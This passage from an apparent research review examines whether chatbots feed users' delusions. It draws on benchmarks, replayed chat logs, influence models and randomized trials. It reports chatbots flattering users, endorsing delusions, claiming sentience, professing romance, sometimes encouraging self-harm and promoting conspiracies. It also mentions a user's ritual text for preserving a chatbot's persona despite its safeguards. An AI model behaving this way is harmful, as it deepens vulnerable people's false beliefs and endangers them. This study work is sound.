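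When the user kept criticising a mistake, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 began with an ordinary apology and became increasingly distressed over the following turns. They also sometimes took on a distressed user's mood. Mythos Preview and the other models released after Opus 4.1 generally did neither, and answered distressed users calmly and supportively.

Repeated criticism tests for a loop better than an escalating script does, because if each criticism is equally harsh, distress should climb only if some of it carries over from turn to turn. However, the simulated user was free to become harsher, and the published scores are for whole conversations, so they can't be used to estimate the carry-over or to tell whether the distress would have levelled off.

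### How much depends on the simulated user

Claude Sonnet 4 performed best of the eight models in *The Psychogenic Machine*, but it scored below GPT-4o on Spiral-Bench. In Sterna and colleagues' test, it never recognised the user's psychosis in 30 days, while GPT-4o did on day 22. It did well with the simulated users in Tim Hua's *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), and Hua concludes that Claude is susceptible to the Spiral-Bench persona in particular. In *AI Craziness Notes*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the difference as that between a person with mental problems and a "would-be internet crackpot". The models may have learned to recognise signs of illness but not to doubt the theories of a cheerful amateur.

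So these tests don't all measure a single level of susceptibility in a model. The results also depend on each designer's theory of how people change. Au Yeung and colleagues derived their four phases largely from media reports and gave each phase three turns. Their scores measure how chatbots respond to that progression, but they aren't evidence that people go through it.

A simulated user that improvises also has built-in assumptions about how people behave. In Spiral-Bench, Kimi K2 plays the user, and how strongly it amplifies an idea depends on the model and its instructions. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody calibrated this simulated user against real conversations. With a more sceptical simulated user, a conversation that would have escalated might settle instead.

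Kimi K2 also has instructions never to end the conversation and to restart it if it stalls. Real people log off, sleep and talk to friends, any of which could interrupt a spiral. In one conversation with GPT-5, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, rode in an ambulance and arrived at the hospital, apparently messaging the chatbot throughout.

### Whether the judges can be trusted

The scores in these tests are fairly noisy. In the ChatGPT audit, the two human graders' scores for each behaviour had a correlation of only 0.41. For harmful advice it was 0.09, so they hardly agreed on what counts as harmful. Both agreed more with GPT-5, which graded the same replies (0.51 and 0.50). GPT-5 was partly grading its own replies, but the human graders reached the same main conclusions, so self-favouritism doesn't explain its good results in the audit.

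Human experts and judge models can agree more often when the criteria are narrower. In Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues' *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which covers much more than delusions, most of the human experts agreed with the judge model in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

The judge's errors weaken the evidence for a loop mainly if they change over the conversation, because a judge that is equally harsh at every turn still gives the right trend. The judge in *The Psychogenic Machine* read the whole conversation up to each reply, so it may have graded a neutral reply more harshly at the end of a delusional exchange than at the beginning. Researchers could check this by having people grade replies without knowing which turn they came from.

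Even a perfect judge can only grade the version of the model that it sees. In the audit, GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in ChatGPT, while GPT-5's harmful behaviours were slightly less common through the API, so there is no simple correction. The ChatGPT website can add its own instructions and filters, or pass a sensitive conversation to another model. Versions also change without notice. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 that OpenAI describes as the one in ChatGPT showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. (The leaderboard score of 87 may belong to a different version, since OpenAI offers the ChatGPT one under a separate name.)

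### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real chat logs, which avoids the need to invent a user. The researchers took 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and other psychological harm, some of whom they reached through the Human Line Project, a support group. They gave each tested model a conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply, which GPT-5.1 judged for 16 behaviours. For the next message, they gave the model the original log again, so it never saw its own earlier replies.

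The original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had shown delusional behaviours such as endorsing the user's delusion in 86.2% of the judgements. Among newer models, the rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.4, 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again, its rate was 50.3%. Much of that drop is probably due to selection, because they had picked excerpts with harmful original replies, and a second attempt will usually be less extreme. The absence of ChatGPT's hidden instructions and its memory of other conversations from the replay may also have contributed.

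Unlike an escalating script, replay also let the researchers keep the user's latest message the same and change only the amount of earlier conversation before it. With 350 more messages of history, models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. In a separate analysis, 100 extra messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown it. The user's latest message can't explain these increases, but length alone might, because the researchers didn't test filler text of the same length, as Ding and colleagues did for coding sessions.

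Replay tests a chatbot on realistic messages, but those messages are fixed, so it can't show how the person would have answered a different chatbot. If GPT-5.4 gently questions a theory at turn 3, the user at turn 4 still responds to the praise that GPT-4o gave. A real user might have calmed down, argued back, or left for a more agreeable chatbot. The tested model is also given a history of endorsements that it might never have written, which could make it look worse than it would in its own conversation.

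## Chat logs of people drawn into delusions

Real chat logs, unlike replays of them, show how a person responded to the chatbot's replies. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere have used these logs to study whether chatbots strengthen people's delusions or only repeat them.

### Mutual reinforcement or an echo

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that a person and a chatbot can take turns reinforcing the same false belief. Suppose a user suspects that colleagues are plotting against them. The chatbot, trained on human ratings that favor agreement, treats the suspicion as reasonable. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states the suspicion more firmly. The chatbot's next reply builds on this firmer version, which is now in the context. Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest risk in people with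 psychosis, who tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, and in isolated people, who have fewer chances to check their ideas with others. In one mathematical model, however, even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief.

To illustrate how a user and a chatbot might influence each other, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both parties. The simulated user complained about not being invited to a team lunch, and another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message. Each party's paranoia predicted the other's next message, with a coefficient of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user. The product of these is about 0.17, so if nothing else carried over, a rise in paranoia would shrink to about a sixth of its size after one full exchange. Influence in both directions is therefore not enough to produce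 a spiral. The instructions also account for part of the result, since they gave the simulated user a level of paranoia and told some of the chatbots to reinforce it.

*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to using it for chatbots because, in the classic form, a psychotic person passes a delusion to a healthy one, and a chatbot isn't psychotic. This is a fair objection to the name, but the proposed loop only requires that the person and the chatbot respond to each other. The paper's more serious point is that nobody knows what most of the people in the reported cases are suffering from.

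*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes the rival explanation that chatbots only echo what users already believe. Delusions have long borrowed from the technology of their time. A classic 1919 paper, cited in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), described an "influencing machine" with invisible wires running to the patient's bed. Radio and television later supplied new material without necessarily causing the illness. If chatbots are similar, the person's belief would have grown in much the same way without them.

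The best test would randomly assign vulnerable people to an agreeable or a sceptical chatbot and compare how many became deluded. No ethics board would allow this, and chat logs are the next best evidence.

### What 19 people's logs contain

Moore and colleagues obtained logs from 19 people, some through a survey and others through the Human Line Project. They left out logs with no sign of delusions. The rest contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half of the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, but the longest has 5,067. Two people account for 48% of the messages.

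Many of the stories begin with something ordinary. One user asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another fell in love with a character while writing a screenplay. After the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly, a third came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

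The physics case is hard to explain as the chatbot echoing the user, because the error came from the chatbot. In other cases the user contributed more. One user asked for a ritual text that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into conversation after conversation. Counting who first stated each belief would test the echo explanation more directly than a few striking cases.

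The researchers developed 28 codes, each for one kind of message, such as a user expressing loneliness or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They began with 53 and refined them over several rounds of reading. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read each message along with the three before it and scored, from 0 to 10, how well it fitted each code. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, and at least 9 for the rest.

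By this method, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages had at least one marker of sycophancy, although a chart caption in the same paper gives the figure as more than 70%. Some of the markers are very broad. About 65% of chatbot messages contained praise or encouragement, and 36% restated what the user had said, which a good listener also does. The paper also had no comparison group of ordinary conversations, so these results can't show that delusional conversations are unusually sycophantic.

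### How far to trust the labels

For each code, the researchers took ten messages that Gemini had flagged and ten chosen at random, and three people rated each message without seeing Gemini's answer. Gemini's answer matched the majority's on 78% of the 560 messages. It flagged 116 messages that most raters said didn't fit the code, and missed only 8 that they said did. Agreement was much higher for some codes than for others.

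| Code | Messages flagged | Confirmed by most raters |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 14 | 13 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 12 | 11 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 12 | 9 |
| User endorses a delusion | 12 | 8 |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance | 13 | 4 |

The claim that chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages therefore looks fairly solid, but the claim that they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of messages does not. Of the 12 user messages labelled delusional that were checked, a third failed. With so small a sample, the true share of correct labels could be anywhere from about 35% to 90%.

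Two researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help only 56% of the time, and encouraged self-harm about 10% of the time. The 10% figure is much less certain, because raters checked ten messages that Gemini had flagged as facilitating self-harm and confirmed only three.

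### Does romance keep people talking?

Moore and colleagues also looked for kinds of message that precede long stretches of conversation. For each code, they fitted

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed)

After either party sent a romantic message, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was on average more than 50% longer.

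This regression would give the same result even if romance didn't keep people talking, though it may well do so. At any given fraction of the way through a conversation, the number of messages remaining depends only on the total length. Halfway through, for example, 500 messages remain in a conversation of 1,000 and 50 in a conversation of 100. So β₁ essentially measures whether romantic messages occur in longer conversations. They would if long conversations tended to turn romantic, or if the most attached users both flirted more and talked longer. Moore and colleagues accept that the topics could be a cause or a result of heavy use. A better test would compare conversations by the same user that had reached message 50, to see whether those with romance by that point lasted longer than those without.

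In another analysis, when a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot did so too within the next three messages were 7.4 times the baseline, and the odds that it claimed sentience were 3.9 times the baseline. But the baseline covers all 19 logs, and some users were far more romantic than others. The ratios therefore reflect both the chatbot's response to a message and differences between users.

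### Four paths of influence

Mehta and colleagues used almost the same logs to estimate who influences whom, and for how long. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, they used Gemini's labels of whether each message endorsed a delusion to model influence from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each party to its own later messages.

Each path works like a leaky tank. A delusional message adds one unit, and a fixed fraction drains away at every turn of the party being influenced. If z(t) is the level at that party's turn t, and u(t) is the number of new delusional messages from the source, then

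z(t) = e^(−λ) × [z(t−1) + u(t)]

The tanks start empty in each new conversation. The decay rate λ sets how fast a tank drains, with a half-life of ln 2 / λ turns. The model multiplies the tank's level by a strength β and adds the result to the log odds that the next message endorses a delusion. One delusional message thus adds β × e^(−λn) to the log odds for the influenced party's n-th message after it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from this formula.

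| Path | Strength β | Decay λ | Half-life in turns | Effect on next message | Effect on third message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.42 |

The user's influence on the chatbot is strong but brief. A delusional message multiplies the odds of a delusional reply by about 3.5 (e^1.25), while a delusional reply multiplies the odds for the user's next message by about 1.7. To find where the two paths cross, set them equal:

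5.68 × e^(−1.51n) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86n)

n = ln(5.68 / 1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86) ≈ 2.3

From the third turn onwards, the chatbot influences the user more than the user influences the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues conclude that people trigger sharp increases in delusion and chatbots sustain them. However, both influences are tiny by the third turn, when the chatbot's message raises the user's odds by only about 10%. Adding up the effect on all later turns gives β / (e^λ − 1), which is 1.61 from user to chatbot and 0.92 from chatbot to user, so each user message still has more total influence than each chatbot message.

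### Why the chatbot's influence on itself is largest

The longest-lasting effects were those of the user's and the chatbot's messages on their own later messages. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages added 1.09 to the log odds that its next one would endorse a delusion, roughly tripling the odds. No other effect averaged more than 0.39.

Most of this follows from how often each side endorsed delusions. Chatbots did so in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3%, and the average level of influence should be roughly the total effect of one delusional message multiplied by how often such messages occur.

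| Path | Total effect of one delusional message | Share of source's messages that are delusional | Product | Average in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to itself | 4.03 | 28.6% | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| User to themselves | 3.00 | 15.3% | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.92 | 28.6% | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 1.61 | 15.3% | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The products are fairly close approximations, although they ignore differences between people and cases where one party sends several messages in a row. They show that the chatbot's greater self-influence comes more from endorsing delusions more often than the user does (1.9 times as often) than from each endorsement having a larger effect (1.3 times as large). This higher frequency also explains why chatbots influence users more, on average, than users influence chatbots, even though each chatbot message has less influence.

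The chatbot's self-influence also stays high for a long time once it has risen. Mehta and colleagues correlated its level at one message with its level some number of messages later. The correlation was distinguishable from zero for up to 17 chatbot messages, compared with 10 messages for users' influence on themselves, 9 for chatbots' influence on users and 4 for users' influence on chatbots.

One delusional reply can't produce this persistence by itself, because after 17 turns it adds only about 0.01 to the log odds. But each such reply makes another more likely, and the new one renews the effect before it fades. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps the delusion going. If they are right, reducing sycophancy towards the user would solve only part of the problem, and recent efforts to train models to be more self-consistent could make it worse.

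That fits Luthra's finding that a model told to be honest soon affirmed the delusion again. But the topic also persists, and a user who spends an hour on faster-than-light travel gives the chatbot a reason to endorse it at every turn. The statistical model has no term for the topic, so its estimate of self-influence can include the effect of a steady topic. Simhi and colleagues' runs of similar questions had the same problem.

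### Prediction and cause

To test the echo explanation, Mehta and colleagues removed the path from chatbot to user, refitted the model and compared the two versions. The comparison relies on *Granger causality*. One series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. Here, the comparison tests whether a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's, given what the user has already written.

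The model fits the labels better when it includes the path. The log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the labels that occurred, was −130,192.91 without the path and −128,698.67 with it. The usual test statistic is twice the difference, about 2,988. With three extra parameters, anything above about 16 is significant at the 0.1% level.

The log-likelihood improved by only about 1%, which means the probability assigned to the correct label rose by a factor of about 1.008 on average over the 180,921 user messages. With this many messages, even a small improvement is highly statistically significant. A small improvement can still come from an effect that matters, because most labels are easy to predict either way. For example, if a user has a 15% chance of endorsing a delusion in the next message, multiplying the odds by 1.7 raises the chance to 23%.

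More fundamentally, a chatbot that only echoes could also pass the test, because the labels record what people wrote, not what they believed. Suppose half of all users hold a delusion that never changes. They express it in 30% of their messages, and the chatbot, echoing it from earlier in the conversation, expresses it in 60% of its replies to them. Users who don't hold the delusion never express it, and the chatbot never expresses it to them. If a user's last message was "Go on" and the chatbot's reply expresses the delusion, the user must hold it, so the chance that their next message expresses it is 30%. If the reply doesn't express it, the chance is only about 7%. The reply is an excellent predictor of the user's next message without influencing the user. Taking more of the user's earlier messages into account would narrow the gap between those two chances, but wouldn't close it, because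 the labels are so noisy.

The labelling could also create a false link between the chatbot's messages and the user's. Gemini was given the three preceding messages as context for each one it labelled, so it may have labelled a vague "Yes, exactly" from the user as delusional only because of what the chatbot had just written. That label is sometimes right, but when it is wrong, it makes the chatbot look more influential than it was.

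The analysis could also miss a real influence because the tanks start empty in each new conversation. A person doesn't stop believing something when they close the window, and ChatGPT can carry memories from one conversation to the next. The chatbot-to-user half-life of 0.81 turns therefore doesn't measure how long someone stays convinced, and an influence that builds up over weeks would hardly appear in the estimates.

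The evidence for the chatbot's half of the loop is better, because experimenters can manipulate it. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues found that longer histories led to more delusional replies. Expressions of attachment also rose, by about 6 percentage points for every 100 extra messages, but sycophancy showed no clear change. This supports the view that a long conversation does more than make a chatbot agreeable. But replaying conversations can't test the chatbot's effect on the person, which is what distinguishes mutual reinforcement from a chatbot echoing the person.

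### One sample, studied several times

The papers by Moore and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues are not independent confirmations. Both use logs from 19 people recruited in the same way, both label the logs with the same method, and their message counts differ by about 0.3%. The *DelusionEval* excerpts come from 18 people in the same collection. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine users. According to Moore and colleagues, many of the people interviewed in that project were also in the log study. The interviews matched the logs, which makes it less likely that the users were joking or writing fiction, but the interviews add few new cases.

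The 19 also chose to take part, and most had already concluded that a chatbot had harmed them. People whose chatbot talked them out of a strange idea have no reason to join a support group. The logs therefore can't show how often chatbots cause delusions, or whether a typical user would respond the same way. Even within the sample, the paths varied a lot from person to person. The standard deviation was about half the average for chatbots' influence on users, and slightly less than half for users' influence on chatbots.

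*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers more cases but has similar limits. It analysed 185 reports submitted to the Human Line Project, about half by the affected people and half by relatives, friends or partners. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. It may have done so in some of the other 52 as well, since a report may not mention what the chatbot said. The most common theme was belief in AI consciousness, but the form for relatives asked about that directly.

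Most of the harms with known dates began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI introduced memory across conversations and admitted that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. This timing is what one would expect from mutual reinforcement, but the number of people using chatbots was also growing, and Morrin and colleagues make no claim about cause.

### Persistence is not yet an attractor

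A delusion that lasts for dozens of messages looks like an attractor, but it might also be a slow drift that hasn't finished. The fitted model gives a rough idea of where its conversations would settle. Let p be the long-run share of the chatbot's messages that endorse a delusion, and q the user's share. If the two take turns and each tank stays at its average level, the estimates for an average participant give

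log odds of p = −2.57 + 4.03p + 1.61q

log odds of q = −2.98 + 0.92p + 3.00q

These equations have a single solution, with p at about 12% and q at about 6%. Even a conversation that begins with nothing but delusional messages falls to those levels. If the chatbot's starting log odds (the −2.57) rise by 0.82, one standard deviation between participants, the only solution becomes about 89% for the chatbot and 15% for the user, and even a conversation that begins sensibly climbs towards it. On these figures, the outcome depends much more on which person and chatbot are talking than on how the conversation starts.

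The calculation leaves out chance, which matters in short conversations. It also can't show that real conversations have an attractor, because the model is built so that every influence fades at a constant rate, which means the effect of a temporary disturbance must fade too. After an interruption, real conversations might return to the delusion or leave it permanently.

The logs contain natural versions of the push test. One user showed the chatbot articles and accounts from their contacts that contradicted its claims about AI sentience, and the chatbot dismissed them. Other users must have asked about something unrelated, such as dinner or a spreadsheet, during a delusional conversation. Researchers could collect these interruptions and check how often and how quickly the delusion came back. They would also need to record whether the user or the chatbot brought it up again.

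## Randomized experiments on how chatbots change their users

Researchers can't tell from chat logs whether a chatbot changes a person's beliefs or only echoes them. They can test this by randomly assigning people to an agreeable or a critical chatbot. The two groups then start with the same beliefs on average, so any later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the chatbot.

For ethical reasons, the trials measure milder changes than delusions, such as how sure people are that they were right in an argument, or how lonely they feel after a month. The effects on someone prone to psychosis could be quite different.

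### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first checked how often chatbots side with people who are in the wrong. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all of these posts, the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, 11 leading models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

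They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how the sycophantic group differed from the critical one.

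| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of these messages after criticism, but in 50% after a sycophantic reply.

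Neither the tone of the reply nor its label made a detectable difference to these judgments. People trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it, but the AI label didn't make them less susceptible to flattery. Simply telling users that they are talking to an AI is unlikely to protect them from it.

The live chat had the smallest effect because criticised participants felt more in the right when the conflict was their own. Working backwards from the percentages, the critical groups scored about 4.2 out of 7 in the live chat, compared with about 3.3 and 3.6 in the other two experiments. The sycophantic groups scored about 5.1 to 5.3 in all three.

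### Does flattery raise certainty, or does criticism lower it?

Every participant received either endorsement or criticism, so the experiments can't separate the two effects. If people would have rated themselves at 5 without any advice, nearly all of the difference would come from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral group and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

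In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built a neutral chatbot by having a model write a reply and then using a second pass to remove any validating language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot did.

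This suggests that criticism may account for much of the effect in the earlier experiments. But if people take neutral replies as approval, both groups may have felt endorsed, leaving little difference between them. Asking people before and after the chat how right they think they are would help to separate these explanations.

An experiment using a task with a correct answer gives clearer evidence that a chatbot's agreement can make users more certain. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule while interacting with an AI. The default behaviour of a popular chatbot made them more confident but brought them no closer to finding the rule.

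A chatbot can strengthen a false belief without writing anything false. Suppose the rule is "even numbers" and someone guesses "multiples of four". If the chatbot offers 8, 12 and 20 as further examples, it is giving accurate information, and each example seems to support the guess. But none of them could expose the mistake, as 6 would, because all three are multiples of four.

### Why people go back

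For this to become a loop, people also have to keep using the chatbot. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality than the critical ones, and were 13% more willing to consult the same source again. They also often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", which matters because in the experiment with human and AI labels, flattery had a larger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

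Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants each hold short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which, and then pick one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

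People's preference for chatbots that agree with them could lead to more agreement in two ways. A person may keep returning to the chatbot that agreed with them. More slowly, developers who train on user ratings or track how many users return may make the next model more agreeable for everyone. The experiments support only the first step in each process, because they measured stated intentions and a single choice rather than what people did over the following months.

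### A small bias that a machine enlarges

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a bias from people to a machine and back. They first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

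Glickman and Sharot then trained an image classifier on those 5,000 answers. It labelled 65.3% of new sets as more sad. A new group of people did the task alone and then with the classifier. On each trial with the classifier, they answered, saw the classifier's answer, and could change their own.

The new group chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone. When they worked with the classifier, they answered each set once before seeing its answer, and 56.3% of these first answers were "more sad". That share rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, so the participants had learned the bias and were applying it without being prompted.

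The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3% bias towards sadness, it reproduced the 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time, since the bias was the only pattern to learn. The bias didn't grow when people replaced the classifier in the chain, and it grew less when participants believed that the classifier was a person.

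The bias, measured as the distance from 50%, was 3.1 points in the first group, 15.3 in the classifier and 11.4 in the last block of the new group. The classifier multiplied the bias by about 5 and the new group then reduced it by about a quarter, so all of the amplification came from the classifier. One trip around the loop multiplied the bias by 3.7, and in the one-line equation from the start of the report, anything above 1 means escalation.

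However, the experiment ran the loop only once, without training a second classifier on the new group's answers. The bias couldn't have kept growing at that rate for long, because it can't exceed 50 points. The classifier also learned its bias in training, whereas a chatbot can pick up a user's leanings from the context within minutes, so the figure of 3.7 doesn't apply to conversations. The loop can also help people, since those who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate.

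### Weeks of use

Friends and family can weaken a spiral by questioning a strange idea. A person who replaces them with chatbots loses that check, which is one reason trials that measure loneliness and social contact matter.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned each person to one of three kinds of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

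The first version of the paper reported, among other differences between the groups, that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness compared with text, though less so among heavy users. But the researchers estimated these differences while holding usage time constant, which weakens the protection that random assignment gives against confounding. Participants decide how much to use a chatbot after being assigned to it, and different people may become heavy users of an engaging voice than of plain text. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

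The trial's more widely quoted finding is that heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. This comparison wasn't randomized, because people chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may simply have used it more. The trial also can't show whether using a chatbot at all makes people lonelier, because everyone in it had one. A year-long survey of more than 2,000 people, described by 404 Media, also linked chatbot use with loneliness, but it wasn't randomized either, so lonely people may have been more likely to use chatbots.

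A much larger French trial did include a group that wasn't asked to talk to chatbots. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that economists asked half of 12,365 adults to have personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the rest went about their normal lives. The chatbot group found the conversations pleasant, but became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the other group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

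The assignment did cause the difference here, but the chatbot itself may not have, since dwelling on personal matters in a diary for four weeks could have a similar effect. A smaller trial of 296 first-semester students included a journal-writing group for comparison. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that two weeks with a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal, whereas texting a randomly chosen fellow student did reduce it.

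The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to testing whether sycophancy builds up. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns about personal situations in which they might be acting unwisely, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

By the end, the group with the sycophantic chatbot was nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with other people than the neutral group did. This is compatible with the French result if using a chatbot reduces time with other people by the same amount whether or not it flatters the user.

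Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, and the feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. No other measure taken after each conversation grew. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the change must have happened in the person. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, and was no higher in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one.

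This result is evidence against a general increase in overconfidence, at least over three weeks. It is weaker evidence against delusional spirals, because participants picked their subjects from a list of 16 and no single belief had much chance to strengthen. A user in a spiral returns to the same idea day after day, often with a chatbot that remembers it. A trial could study this more safely by having people discuss one harmless theory for several weeks and rate their belief in it each time.

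### Conversations that weaken a false belief

Conversations with a chatbot can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it with evidence tailored to their reasons. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. The debunking reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell.

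Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that Costello and colleagues' public dataset included extra rows created by a coding mistake, and that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently. In September 2026, they released corrected data, which included 2,044 people in the main analyses and showed the same reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan reports in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he reproduced the results in two separate experiments, so the finding looks solid.

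The follow-up resembles the push test for an attractor, applied to a person. One conversation pushed the belief down, and two months later it hadn't returned to its old level. In the one-line equation, a person's belief in this experiment would have an *a* close to 1, meaning it stays roughly where the last push left it. If pushes in the other direction also last, the effects of repeated agreement from a chatbot could accumulate. Psychotic delusions may behave differently, because psychiatrists define them partly by their resistance to evidence.

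Later experiments suggest that the effect is fairly general. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the dialogue, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues found that similar conversations reduced belief in election fraud among Republicans who had endorsed it, with the largest drops among the firmest believers. In *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, Uko (2026) reports that debunking also works on emerging theories.

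For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed models to argue either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants trusted the AI more when it had argued for the conspiracy. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

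Unlike a sycophantic chatbot, the debunking chatbot keeps arguing against the theory however firmly the user states it, so it doesn't reinforce the user's belief by agreeing. Outside an experiment, though, a believer can switch to a chatbot that agrees.

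## Mathematical models of the loop

In the debunking trials, a single conversation changed a person's belief, and the change lasted for months. Whether the effects of many small pushes add up, cancel out or level off depends on how the person and the chatbot respond to each other. Several groups have modeled this with equations. Most of these models have little or no data behind them, but they help show which assumptions lead to a stable level and which lead to a spiral.

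### A rational user and a chatbot that aims to please

Chandra and colleagues published an early formal model of delusional spirals in February 2026, and Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, restates and extends it. A user is undecided between two claims, one true and one false. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. The probability that they state the true claim equals their current belief in it.
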